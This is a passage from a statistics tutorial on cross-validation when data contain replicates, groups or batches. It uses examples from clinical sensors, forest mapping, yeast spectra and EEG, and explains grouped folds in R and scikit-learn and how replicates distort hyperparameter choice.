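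Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people with ten features and 100 records each, and generated ten more people to measure the true error. The subject-wise estimate stayed close to the true error and the record-wise estimate was far too low, though the gap narrowed as they increased the number of people from 4 to 32. They then examined 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 of which had split by record. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

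Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He took the paper to make three claims and disputed each of them.

The first claim is that record-wise splitting makes the test data depend on the training data. Little answered that records can cluster by person and still be independent of one another. In his model, each record comes from a mixture of people, and once the person is known, the other records add no information about it. A random split of such data gives two independent sets with the same distribution. This is correct if future records come from the same people. If they come from new people, each person's typical level is a random draw shared by all of that person's records, so those records are correlated. Little had the first case in mind, and Saeb and colleagues had the second. The theorem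 Rabinowicz and Rosset published three years later supports each position in its own case.

The second claim is that subject-wise splitting estimates the error correctly. Little replied that people differ so much that a held-out person has a different distribution from the training set. In a Parkinson's data set, he found such a mismatch for every person on the feature he examined. He argued that a model can't learn a pattern that only the held-out person shows, so subject-wise splitting makes models underfit, which might explain the higher errors that Saeb and colleagues had found. But the same mismatch arises whenever a real diagnostic device is used on a new patient. Saeb and colleagues answered that if they recruit participants at random, an unseen participant is for practical purposes indistinguishable from the rest of the population. Little's related point about variance is harder to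 dismiss, because an average over a dozen very different people is an uncertain estimate even when it is unbiased.

The third claim is that subject-wise splitting matches the clinical use. Little objected that it does not remove confounding. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease and do equally well on held-out people from the same study. He feared that researchers would trust such a result because it followed the prescribed method. He suggested running both splits, treating an unexpected gap between them as a sign of confounding with identity, and then removing the confound. The example is sound, but it concerns another target, a population in which age and disease are less closely linked. If the study contains no young patients or old healthy people, no split of its records can represent that population.

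The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed that a different split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it. He still sided with Saeb and colleagues on diagnosis. He wrote the outcome as a function of the measurements X and a confound Z, such as the person's identity. Predicting for new people requires an average over all values of Z, so each person belongs entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Predicting the course of a known patient's illness requires the error given that patient's Z, so the patient's earlier measurements must be in the training set and the later ones in the test set.

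In their reply, Saeb and colleagues said that record-wise validation on a small data set would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They accepted that no bias arises when a model cannot learn the differences between people, but said they had never seen this in biomedical data. It later happened in some simulations by Hornung and colleagues. Saeb and colleagues also conceded that subject-wise estimates can still be too optimistic, because developers adjust their models after seeing the results on all participants.

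Some later researchers concluded from this exchange that true performance lies between the two estimates. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, describes running both splits as best practice, on the grounds that record-wise estimates are too high and subject-wise estimates too low. Running both is a useful diagnostic, but the two results are misleading as a range for performance on new animals, because the record-wise figure estimates performance on animals already in the data. The study trained on 22 animals at a time and tested on the other two, so the smaller training set should lower the subject-wise estimate only modestly.

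### A device that measures known patients again

Suppose the blood pressure device from the start of this section goes only to patients whose pressure a clinic has already measured with a cuff. The device will then have each patient's earlier records, and its error will be 4. Subject-wise splitting leaves out whole patients and would give an error of 10, which is much too pessimistic. Record-wise splitting gives an error of 1, which is too optimistic because it assumes that the model has cuff readings from the same day. Cross-validation should instead leave out all of a patient's records from one day together.

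The order of the days can also matter. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that ordinary cross-validation is suitable when a future record of a known subject falls at a random time within the period studied. If the device must predict beyond that period, future records have a different distribution of times, and neither their theorem nor their correction applies. Saeb and colleagues similarly noted in their reply that a random split uses a patient's later states to predict earlier ones, which no clinic can do. Holding out each patient's last days is closer to real use.

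The same hierarchy applies to the activity data. A phone that first records its owner performing all six activities should have a lower error than the 7% found for strangers. It may not reach the 2% found with record-wise folds, though, because those folds put short stretches of the same recordings in both the training and test sets.

### Filling in a map or predicting a new region

Neighbouring places resemble each other much as replicates do, and ecologists disagree about how to allow for this. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite images, climate and terrain. For reference values, they combined inventories of 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km.

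Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53. Holding out 44 geographical clusters in turn reduced R² to 0.14, and the typical error of 77.5 tonnes per hectare was close to the 82 obtained by always predicting the mean. Another test held out 1,000 squares one at a time and removed all training squares within a given distance of the test square. R² was 0.50 with no exclusion zone, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only the coordinates of each square did just as well as the one with satellite and environmental data.

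In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected that a map's accuracy is its average error over all the squares it covers, including those next to a measured one. To test the methods, they needed the true value in every square, so they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They sampled 500 squares, fitted a random forest, and compared each method's error estimate with the actual error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

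Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the squares were spread evenly or at random over the area, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic under all three designs, and the one with a 350 km wide exclusion zone was far too pessimistic. Only testing on a separate random sample of the area always gave an unbiased estimate. Wadoux and colleagues recommend this whenever researchers can collect one.

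The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wadoux and colleagues estimate the average error within the area mapped, while Ploton and colleagues measure the error far from any data. The African inventories lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them. In the Amazon experiment, random cross-validation was too optimistic for data clustered like this, even when the aim was only to fill in the map. A fair overall figure would weight the results at each distance by how many squares of the map lie that far from an inventory. The objection also doesn't affect Ploton and colleagues' finding that the satellite and environmental variables add little information about biomass if coordinates alone predict it equally well.

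### Yeast spectra from three plates

*Leave-one-batch-out cross-validation reveals strong batch effects* (2026), a Raman study published by Arcadia Science, shows that the unit to hold out can be larger than the specimen. The researchers grew nine strains of yeast from two species, dried them on a steel plate and took 25 spectra of each strain. They repeated the procedure three times, each time with new cultures and a new plate, on a new date. After quality control, 248 spectra remained.

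They scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With random five-fold cross-validation, a random forest identified the strain with a median score of 0.79. When they held out one whole plate at a time, the score fell to 0.32. Another classifier identified the plate a spectrum came from almost perfectly, even for strains missing from its training data.

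A model cannot identify the strain from the plate alone, because every plate carried all nine strains. Random folds probably helped the model by letting it use features of the individual dried spots, since each strain had one spot per plate and spectra from the same spot ended up in both the training and test sets. This explanation also fits what happened when the researchers removed the average differences between plates. The classifier could no longer identify the plate, but its score for strains on a held-out plate rose only to 0.39. As the researchers point out, even that score is not a valid estimate for a new plate, because they used all three plates to calculate the adjustment.

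Holding out single spots would remove their replicates from the training data but leave in other spots from the same plate. The resulting estimate would apply to a new culture on a plate the model was trained on, but a laboratory identifying yeast next month will use a new plate. The species, by contrast, were easy to tell apart on a held-out plate, with a score of 0.97, so the differences between them were large enough to carry over from one plate to the next, at least within this laboratory.

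## Holding out whole samples: procedure, justification and costs

Grouped hold-out works like ordinary cross-validation, except that the analyst assigns whole groups to folds instead of single records. All scans of a sample, or all spectra from a plate, then enter the test set together. In the forum thread on soybean meal, Dave Hopkins likewise said that cross-validation with triplicate scans is valid only if it leaves out all three in the same round. Chemometricians call the records left out in one round a segment, so they also use the term segment-wise cross-validation.

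The full procedure has five steps:

1. Name the group, which is the largest unit that will be new when the model is used. For Malik's 90 spectra this is a sample, and for the yeast laboratory it is a plate.
2. Give each group a fold number, which all of its records inherit.
3. Set aside all records of one fold. Use only the remaining groups to fit everything that learns from data, including the average spectrum to subtract, the scaling, any selection of wavelengths and the regression itself.
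4. Apply these fitted steps unchanged to the held-out records and predict their values.
5. Repeat this for every other fold, pool the squared errors of all n records, and take the root of their average.

If the analyst also has to choose the number of components, that choice is part of step 3 and requires separate grouped folds within the training data.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong in spectroscopy because two common corrections for scattered light look alike. Standard normal variate rescales each spectrum by its own mean and standard deviation, so a chemist can safely apply it to the whole table before the split. Multiplicative scatter correction usually adjusts each spectrum towards the average spectrum of the data set, so the chemist has to recompute that average from the training samples in every round. Baygin and colleagues likewise allow a fixed conversion of units before the split but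 require anything estimated from the data to come after it.

### Why the estimate is honest for new samples

Folds of whole samples meet the condition of Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorem if the samples are independent draws from the same source. Suppose a model is fitted to 29 of 30 samples, leaving out the twelfth. Its expected error is the same on the twelfth sample as on a new sample from that source, because both were drawn in the same way and neither was used to fit the model.

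The argument holds no matter how the three scans of a sample resemble each other, because they are always on the same side of the split. It also holds for any algorithm and, unlike the correction CV_c, does not require a model of the covariances.

The earlier example, with a variance of 9 between samples and 1 between replicates, confirms this. A model that ignores the spectra and predicts the average of its training records has a squared error of 10.31 on a new sample. Leave-one-out estimated this error as 9.91. Leaving out one sample at a time trains the model on 87 records from 29 samples and gives an estimate of 10 + 9/29 + 1/87 = 10.32.

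Hornung and colleagues credit the method to Brenning and Lausen, who proposed it in 2008 for paired data, such as measurements of a patient's two eyes. But the idea is older. In 1991 John Rice and Bernard Silverman, working with data that had a whole curve for each subject, chose how much to smooth the average curve by leaving out one subject's curve at a time. Spectroscopists were also sharing the rule before 2008. In a 2005 thread on the near-infrared forum, one member asked another whether he had left out two scans at a time, because with duplicate scans, leaving out only one was certain to make the error look smaller than it was.

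### Splitting the 90 spectra in software

In R's pls package, the function `cvsegments` creates the folds. Its argument `nrep` gives the number of consecutive rows that belong to one object. R Documentation's *Generate segments for cross-validation* states that these rows always stay in the same fold. The default is 1, so the function treats each row as a separate object unless the chemist changes `nrep`. For Malik's table, `cvsegments(90, 10, nrep = 3)` produces ten folds of three samples each, and `cvsegments(90, 30, nrep = 3)` leaves out one sample at a time.

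In the source code, by Mevik, Wehrens and Liland, the function divides 90 by 3, assigns the numbers 1 to 30 to folds as if each were a single row, and then replaces each number i with the rows 3(i − 1) + 1 to 3(i − 1) + 3, so sample 5 becomes rows 13 to 15. With 30 folds, the function labels the result "leave-one-out", although each round leaves out three records. A paper that copies this label into its methods section will read as if it had wrongly left out one record at a time.

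The function relies entirely on row order. If the chemist discards one bad scan, the remaining 89 rows are not divisible by three and the function stops with an error. A table with two scans of one sample and four of another is more dangerous, because it still has 90 rows and the function gives no error. If these are samples 10 and 20, the function treats both scans of sample 10 and the first scan of sample 11 as replicates of one sample. The misalignment continues through sample 20, so leaving out three rows at a time puts scans of each sample from 11 to 20 in both the training and test sets. R Documentation advises users always to inspect the resulting segments.

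When samples have unequal numbers of replicates, the chemist can specify the segments manually. If `id` is a column of sample names, `split(seq_along(id), id)` returns a list with one segment per sample, whatever the order of the rows. The fitting functions accept this list through their `segments` argument.

Without sample names, whether replicates stay together depends on the fold pattern and the row order. Interleaved folds of every tenth row, which chemometricians call venetian blinds, always put adjacent replicates in different folds. Contiguous blocks keep every sample whole only if the block length is a multiple of three. The Eigenvector software's default number of splits is the square root of the number of rows, rounded to the nearest whole number, which is nine for 90 rows. Each block then has ten rows, and six of the eight boundaries cut through a sample.

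If the chemist instead scans all 30 samples once, then repeats the whole set twice, each sample's replicates are 30 rows apart. Taking every tenth row as a fold now keeps each sample's replicates together, while contiguous blocks of nine or ten rows put them all in different folds. Setting `nrep = 3` groups rows from three unrelated samples.

Eigenvector also lists random subsets as a way to avoid the replicate trap, preferably with many splits and many iterations. That advice is wrong for a table like Malik's. Even if the chemist holds out a random half of the records, 76% of the held-out records still have a replicate in the training half, and repeating the split does not change this percentage. The software's custom option solves the problem by letting the user supply a fold number for each row, so numbering the rows 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on keeps each sample whole.

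Interleaving helps when the chemist has sorted the samples by content, because every fold then covers the whole range. In R, combining `type = "interleaved"` with `nrep = 3` keeps this advantage without the leak, because the function then puts every tenth sample, instead of every tenth row, in the same fold.

Scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library for Python, uses group labels instead of row positions. Its user guide, *Cross-validation: evaluating estimator performance*, describes several grouped splitters, which correspond to the R commands as follows:

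| Purpose | R, pls package | Python, scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one sample at a time | `cvsegments(90, 30, nrep = 3)` | `LeaveOneGroupOut()` |
| Ten folds of whole samples | `cvsegments(90, 10, nrep = 3)` | `GroupKFold(n_splits=10)` |
| Whole samples with balanced classes | `stratify`, with one entry per sample | `StratifiedGroupKFold()` |
| 100 random splits, ten samples held out | Segments listed by hand | `GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=100, test_size=10)` |

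The last row is the correct version of Malik's plan for 100 random splits. The most familiar function in the library, `train_test_split`, cannot take groups into account. The shortcut `cv=5`, which does not shuffle the rows, can also split a sample across folds. For a regression, it cuts Malik's table into blocks of 18 rows, which happen to contain six whole samples each. But if he deletes one scan of the first sample, all four boundaries between the blocks fall inside a sample.

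### Averaging the replicates first

Averaging the scans of each sample before modelling also makes leave-one-out safe, but the error estimate then applies to an averaged measurement.

Suppose content varies between samples with a variance of 9, and a single scan measures it with a noise variance of 1. The best prediction from one scan multiplies the reading's distance from the mean by a weight of 0.9, and its mean squared error is 0.9. If a laboratory averages three scans per sample, the noise variance falls to 1/3, the best weight rises to 0.96, and the mean squared error falls to 0.32. The laboratory correctly reports an RMSE of 0.57. If a user takes only one scan per sample, the weight of 0.96 is too large for the noisier reading, and the RMSE is 0.97.

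The remedy is to use the same measurement protocol in both places. One member of the lignin forum thread *NIR Model Calibration for Wood Chemistry* (2016) gives the equivalent advice for laboratory analyses and says that anyone who submits the calibration samples in replicate must do the same for the validation samples.

The chemist can estimate both errors from the same models by keeping the single scans and holding out whole samples. Scoring each held-out scan separately gives the single-scan error of 0.9. Averaging the three predictions for each held-out sample before scoring gives an error of 0.36, only slightly worse than that of the model trained on averages. Keeping the scans in separate rows also lets the chemist spot a bad scan, which an average would hide.

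### A noisier estimate

Holding out whole samples makes the error estimate less precise. In the example with variances 9 and 1, if both deviations are normally distributed, leave-one-out estimates the recognising model's squared error as 1.47, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Leaving out whole samples gives an estimate of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A chemist who chose the method with the smaller standard deviation would choose leave-one-out, even though its estimate is too low by 8.5.

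The extra noise comes from having only 30 samples, and no method of splitting can remove it. Scanning each sample ten times instead of three lowers the standard deviation only from 2.41 to 2.35. Halving the standard deviation takes 120 samples. Repeating the grouped folds with new random assignments helps when there are few folds, but it removes only the variation due to the assignment. Any standard error reported with the estimate also has to allow for the correlation between records of the same sample.

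### Smaller training sets

Each round trains on fewer samples than the final model, so grouped estimates are somewhat too high. The size of this bias depends on how close the model is to its limit. For the least-squares model that fits random fingerprint features of each sample, the expected squared errors are:

| Fingerprint features | Leave out one record | Leave out one sample | Ten folds of whole samples | True error on a new sample |
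|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 20 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 66 | 122 | 55 |

With six features, both grouped estimates are within 3% of the true error. With 24 features and 30 samples, losing even one training sample has a large effect, and the ten-fold estimate is more than twice the true error. Both grouped estimates clearly show that such a model is unfit for use, while the record-wise estimate makes it look like the best of the four.

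The traditional case for leave-one-out therefore still applies, as long as each fold leaves out one whole sample. This gives the least pessimistic estimate of any grouped scheme, and for Malik's table it takes 30 fits, compared with 90 for leaving out single records.

### Unequal groups and missing classes

When groups differ in size, the analyst has to decide how to weight them. Baygin and colleagues give two formulas for G groups, where group g has n_g records:

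pooled error = (1/n) Σ_g Σ_{i in g} L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ*)

equal-group error = (1/G) Σ_g [ (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ*) ]

Suppose 29 samples have three scans each and a mean squared error of 1, and one difficult sample has 30 scans and a mean squared error of 10. The pooled error, averaged over all scans, is 3.3, and the equal-group error, averaged over samples, is 1.3. The pooled figure is appropriate if difficult samples will supply more scans in future use. If the extra scans were an accident of the study, the equal-group figure is the better estimate for a typical new sample. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both figures and the results for individual groups.

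In classification, some folds may contain no cases of a rare class. If only four of 30 patients have a disease, at least six of ten patient-wise folds contain none of them, and the AUC for those folds is undefined. Scikit-learn's `StratifiedGroupKFold` reduces the problem by assigning the groups with the most uneven class mix first, each to the fold that keeps the classes most evenly spread across folds. Four patients can still fill at most four folds, so the analyst may have to use four folds or fewer.

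Another option is to pool the held-out predictions and compute a single AUC. However, each training set contains slightly fewer cases of the held-out class, which can push the scores in the wrong direction. The same negative correlation affects leave-one-out on independent records.

### Samples that differ in kind

Eigenvector warns of an "ill-conditioned trap", in which the test samples lie outside the range of the training samples and the error estimate is too pessimistic. If a chemist sorts a table by protein content and holds out contiguous blocks, the last block contains all the samples with the highest protein, so the model has to extrapolate. Assigning whole samples at random, or interleaving them, mostly avoids this.

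Holding out whole samples is still a problem when the laboratory chose its samples by design. A chemist who prepares mixtures at the corners of a concentration range has no second sample near each corner. Holding out a corner sample forces the model to extrapolate, but future samples will mostly lie inside the range. The justification for grouped hold-out assumes that samples were drawn at random, so it doesn't cover this case. Eigenvector's custom option can keep the corner samples in every training set. The error estimate then comes only from the interior samples and applies only to future samples like them.

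If the samples were drawn at random and some are simply unusual, their high errors belong in the estimate, because future samples will sometimes be unusual too.

### An experiment with short and long brain recordings

*k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023) provides the strongest experimental evidence that grouping can be too pessimistic. The study examined systems that infer a person's mental state from electrical brain recordings (EEG). Researchers in this field often record one state for a minute or more and cut the recording into short records. Each continuous recording, called a trial, is then a group.

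White and Power asked 12 people to read, listen to speech or rest, in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. They recorded six minutes per task at each trial length and cut the signal into 5-second records, which gave 72 records per task at each length. A 60-second trial gave 12 records, a 15-second trial three, and a 5-second trial one. The 5-second trials came in random order and had no replicates, so White and Power used the accuracy on them as the ground truth. They used three classifiers and four types of signal feature to compare random six-fold cross-validation with block-wise folds, which keep all records from a trial together.

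Listening and resting were hard to tell apart, and here the results differed most. The averages over the four feature types were:

| Classifier | Ground truth | Random folds, 60 s | Block-wise folds, 60 s | Random folds, 15 s | Block-wise folds, 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 64.4% | 74.6% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 65.1% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 67.4% | 64.6% |
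| Nearest neighbours | 61.4% | 71.8% | 54.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |

The gaps were largest for the nearest-neighbour classifier using band power, the strength of the signal in different frequency ranges. Its ground-truth accuracy was 62.8%, while random folds gave 78.0% and block-wise folds gave 51.5%. According to the abstract, random folds inflated accuracy "by up to 25%" and block-wise folds underestimated it by as much as 11%. These gaps are about 15 and 11 percentage points, and the 25% is close to the relative increase from 62.8% to 78.0%.

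White and Power then shuffled the labels between whole trials, which removed any real difference between the tasks. With random folds, the same nearest-neighbour classifier still scored 76.7%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from recognising trials. Reading and resting were much easier to tell apart, and random folds did not overstate the ground-truth accuracy of about 93%. Block-wise folds still underestimated it by about four to six points with 60-second trials.

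The small number of independent training trials explains the shortfall of the block-wise folds more simply than a flaw in grouping does. With five-second trials, each model trained on 60 trials per task. With 60-second trials, the block-wise models had the same number of records, but from only five trials per task. A classifier with five independent examples of each state should perform worse on a new trial than one with 60. With 15-second trials, the models had 20 training trials per task, and the average shortfall on the harder pair was only 0.6 points. The "ground truth" is therefore the accuracy achievable with many short trials, while the block-wise figure estimates how accurately a classifier trained on a few long trials will classify the next one. White and Power note that block-wise testing is closer to how a working device trains and predicts.

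They also tuned each classifier with MATLAB's default optimiser, which splits the data by record. This may have favoured settings that help the classifier recognise trials, and so lowered the block-wise scores further.

With shuffled labels, block-wise folds should score 50%, but White and Power's average was about 45% for reading and resting with 60-second trials. The low score follows from the trial counts, though White and Power suspected shortcomings in the method that are not yet fully understood. Shuffling gave each label three reading trials and three resting trials. Holding out a reading trial leaves its label with two reading trials and three resting ones, so the classifier tends to associate that label with rest and misclassify the held-out trial. This effect should be weak when the tasks are hard to distinguish, and the average was about 51% for listening and resting with 60-second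 trials. It should also be weak when there are many trials, and the average was 49% for reading and resting with 15-second trials.

White and Power recommend using shorter trials and reporting accuracy for random folds, for block-wise folds, and for random folds with labels shuffled by trial. Shorter trials are the most useful suggestion, because they provide more independent groups for the same recording time. The shuffled result is also valuable, because it shows how much a classifier can gain from recognising trials. But the random-fold accuracy is useless as an estimate of accuracy on a new trial.

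The problem may be larger in other EEG experiments. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, point out that a popular test of mental workload uses blocks of 4 to 15 minutes, much longer than White and Power's trials. They analysed three data sets with 74 participants in total, who had to remember items from several steps back in a sequence. Ignoring the blocks when splitting the data changed the accuracy by up to 12.7% for a classifier that compares each record's pattern of correlations between electrodes with the average pattern of each class, and by up to 30.4% for a classifier that first learns combinations of electrodes from the labels. The choice of folds can therefore change the result of comparing the two classifiers. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a review in which 93% of studies named their cross-validation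 method but only 25% explained how they had split the data.

### Leaks that grouping does not catch

Grouped folds reliably keep replicates together only if the group labels are correct. If a laboratory logs the same bag of grain under two numbers, or a hospital registers one patient twice, the duplicates can still be split between the training and test data. The same happens when rotated copies of an image each get their own identifier. Baygin and colleagues suggest searching for near-perfect matches between the training and test data. With spectra, a chemist can compare each held-out record with its nearest training record. If the two are as close as scans of one sample normally are, the labels need checking.

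Samples can also share a batch, as the yeast spectra on one plate did. If Malik had scanned ten samples on each of three days and wanted to predict on a future day, the groups would be the days, and the table would have only three. Baygin and colleagues advise reporting the result for each group separately when there are so few, because three results give little information about the full range of future conditions.

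Fitting preprocessing to all the data causes a separate leak, which can occur even when every record is its own group. Baygin and colleagues illustrate it with a constructed dataset of 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 noise features. Using all 60 cases to select the features that best match the labels before cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Selecting the features again within each training set lowers it to 51.7%.

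A shuffling test can detect this last leak if the analyst reruns the whole procedure, including the selection, on the shuffled labels. The analyst must shuffle labels between whole groups to detect leakage through replicates as well. When White and Power shuffled the labels of single records instead, random folds scored between 48% and 52%, so the test did not reveal the leak. Scikit-learn's `permutation_test_score` also shuffles single records by default, so with record-wise folds it can return a low p-value for a model that only recognises samples. Neither form of shuffling reveals duplicates with different identifiers or samples from a shared batch, because it gives them unrelated labels, which removes the connection that the model exploits.

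## How replicates mislead the choice of hyperparameters

Analysts use cross-validation to choose hyperparameters as well as to estimate error. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before fitting, such as the number of PLS components or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model. Analysts usually cross-validate the model at each candidate value and keep the value with the lowest error. If replicates of the same sample fall in different folds, they can make the reported error too low and may also lead the analyst to choose a worse model. A later test on new samples would correct the error estimate but would not improve the model.

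A wrong figure doesn't always mean a wrong choice. Let T(a) be the true error of setting a on new samples, and L(a) its optimism, the amount by which cross-validation understates that error. On average, cross-validation then selects the setting with the lowest T − L. If the optimism is the same for every setting, it lowers the whole curve and leaves the minimum in place. The choice goes wrong only if some settings gain more than others. Suppose that cross-validation picks a although b is truly better. Then T(a) − L(a) is at most T(b) − L(b), and rearranging gives

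T(a) − T(b) ≤ L(a) − L(b)

A bad choice therefore never adds more error than the difference in optimism between the two settings. Flexible settings usually have more optimism because they can adapt more closely to what the replicates share. An exception is the Californian house values that Rabinowicz and Rosset analysed, where the smaller models had the most optimism.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

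Take the 30 samples with three records each, a variance of 9 between samples and 1 between replicates. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts the average content of the k training records with the most similar spectra. Suppose that replicates of one sample always lie closest together, and that similarity between different samples is unrelated to content. The expected squared errors under leave-one-out are easy to derive for small k:

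- With k = 1, the model returns the value of one other replicate. Both records contain the same sample deviation b, which cancels, so the error is the difference between two independent replicate deviations. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2.
- With k = 2, the model averages both remaining replicates, which halves their noise. The error is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.
- With k = 3, the model has run out of replicates and must include a record of an unrelated sample. The prediction contains only two thirds of the correct b and one third of a wrong one. Each of these mistakes adds 9/9 = 1. The tested record's own deviation adds 1 and the noise of the three neighbours adds 1/3, for a total of 3.3.

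Leave-one-out therefore picks k = 2. For a new sample, however, the two nearest records are replicates of some other sample. The difference between the two samples' deviations has a variance of 18, and the replicate noise adds 1.5, for an error of 19.5. With one sample left out, averaging the remaining 87 records gives 10.3, as before. Other values of k follow in the same way:

| k | Leave-one-out error | Error with whole samples held out | True error on a new sample |
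|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 87 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

A chemist who relies on leave-one-out will report an RMSE of 1.2 for a model whose true RMSE is 4.4. Grouped cross-validation would lead the chemist to choose the model that averages everything, which has an RMSE of 3.2. That model is useless as a calibration, as the grouped estimate shows, but it is the best available when the spectra contain no transferable signal. Leave-one-out is also nearly right about this model's RMSE. It leads to the wrong choice mainly because it underestimates the RMSE much more at k = 2.

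This is an extreme case. In a real calibration, samples with similar spectra usually have similar content, so a moderate k predicts new samples reasonably well and a small k does less harm. The result also depends on the ICC. With the same arrangement of spectra, leave-one-out picks k = 2 if the ICC is above 0.43 and k = 3 if it is between 0.30 and 0.43. Below 0.30 it picks the average of all the other records, which is also the right choice for new samples. The leave-one-out error can still be slightly too low, as it is at an ICC of 0.2.

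### Smoothing a curve with correlated errors

Statisticians have known this effect for decades from a simpler problem, that of recovering a smooth curve m from noisy values yᵢ = m(xᵢ) + eᵢ measured at n evenly spaced points. A kernel estimate takes a weighted average of the observations near each point, and its bandwidth h sets the width of that neighborhood. A small bandwidth makes the estimate follow the noise, while a large one flattens real features of the curve. When the errors eᵢ are independent, leave-one-out cross-validation is a sensible way to choose h.

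When neighbouring errors are positively correlated, it chooses a bandwidth that is too small. De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011), in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, split the expected cross-validated error into three parts:

E[CV(h)] = (1/n) Σ E(m(xᵢ) − m̂ᵢ*)² + σ² − (2/n) Σ Cov(m̂ᵢ*, eᵢ)

Here m̂ᵢ* is the estimate at xᵢ made without observation i. The first term is the error in the curve, which the analyst wants to minimise. The second is the noise variance, which doesn't depend on h. The last is the optimism, the same kind of covariance as in Rabinowicz and Rosset's formula. It grows as the bandwidth shrinks, because a narrow kernel puts most of its weight on the closest neighbours, whose errors are most correlated with eᵢ.

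Hart (1991) proved in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors* that if the errors are correlated enough and there are many observations, cross-validation chooses a curve that almost passes through every data point. Even a correlation of 0.164 between neighbouring errors is enough for the Epanechnikov kernel, a common choice whose weights form a parabola, if each error includes a fixed fraction of the previous one.

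Hart explains that cross-validation selects for good predictions of the observations, which differ from good estimates of the curve when the errors are correlated. If neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, the best prediction of yᵢ is m(xᵢ) plus ρ/(1 + ρ²) times the sum of the two adjacent errors, a factor of 0.4 when ρ = 0.5. A kernel estimate can come close to this prediction only with a very small bandwidth.

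De Brabanter and colleagues showed the effect on 200 simulated observations, spaced 0.005 apart, with four levels of correlation:

| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Bandwidth from ordinary cross-validation | Bandwidth from their corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The best bandwidth increases with positive correlation, because correlated errors take more averaging to cancel. For large samples, De Brabanter and colleagues show that it grows by a factor of (1 + 2Σρₖ)^(1/5), where ρₖ is the correlation between errors k steps apart. At a correlation of 0.61 this factor is about 1.33, which raises the best bandwidth from 0.09 to 0.12. Ordinary cross-validation chose a bandwidth about 17 times smaller.

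Other automatic methods have the same problem, and *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews how several popular ones break down. If the errors are negatively correlated, the chosen bandwidth is too large rather than too small. As with replicates, the right choice depends on what is being estimated. A tiny bandwidth is reasonable for filling in a missing observation between two measured ones, but harmful for estimating the curve itself.

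One remedy is to also leave out the l nearest observations on each side of the tested one. This resembles leaving out a whole sample, but a time series has no natural boundary, so some correlation beyond l steps may remain. To find l, De Brabanter and colleagues first smooth the data with a kernel whose weight falls to zero at its centre. Such a kernel removes the covariance term without knowledge of the correlation, but it estimates the curve less accurately. They therefore use it only to obtain residuals, and set l to the shortest distance at which the residuals are no longer significantly correlated. Liu and Kong (2025) point out that most methods based on such kernels work only for evenly spaced points in one dimension.

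Replicates are easier to handle because the analyst knows where each group ends. Independent samples have no covariance with one another, so leaving out a whole sample removes the term completely. *Kernel estimation of bivariate time-varying coefficient model for longitudinal data* (2021) chooses its bandwidth this way for repeated measurements of people, keeping all of a subject's observations in one fold.

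### Why leave-one-out favours too many PLS components

Adding PLS components, like reducing a bandwidth, lets the model follow the training data more closely. In the earlier example with no transferable signal, the leave-one-out error fell with every added fingerprint feature, so minimizing that error would have meant choosing the largest candidate model.

A more realistic calibration captures some real signal first. Suppose that the first few components account for 8 of the 9 units of variance between samples, which leaves 1 unit between samples and 1 between replicates. Random features that are identical in a sample's three replicates again stand in for the superfluous components. The expected squared errors are then:

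| Superfluous features | Leave-one-out | Whole samples held out | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| 15 | 1.91 | 3.54 | 3.43 |
| 24 | 1.72 | 10.0 | 8.40 |

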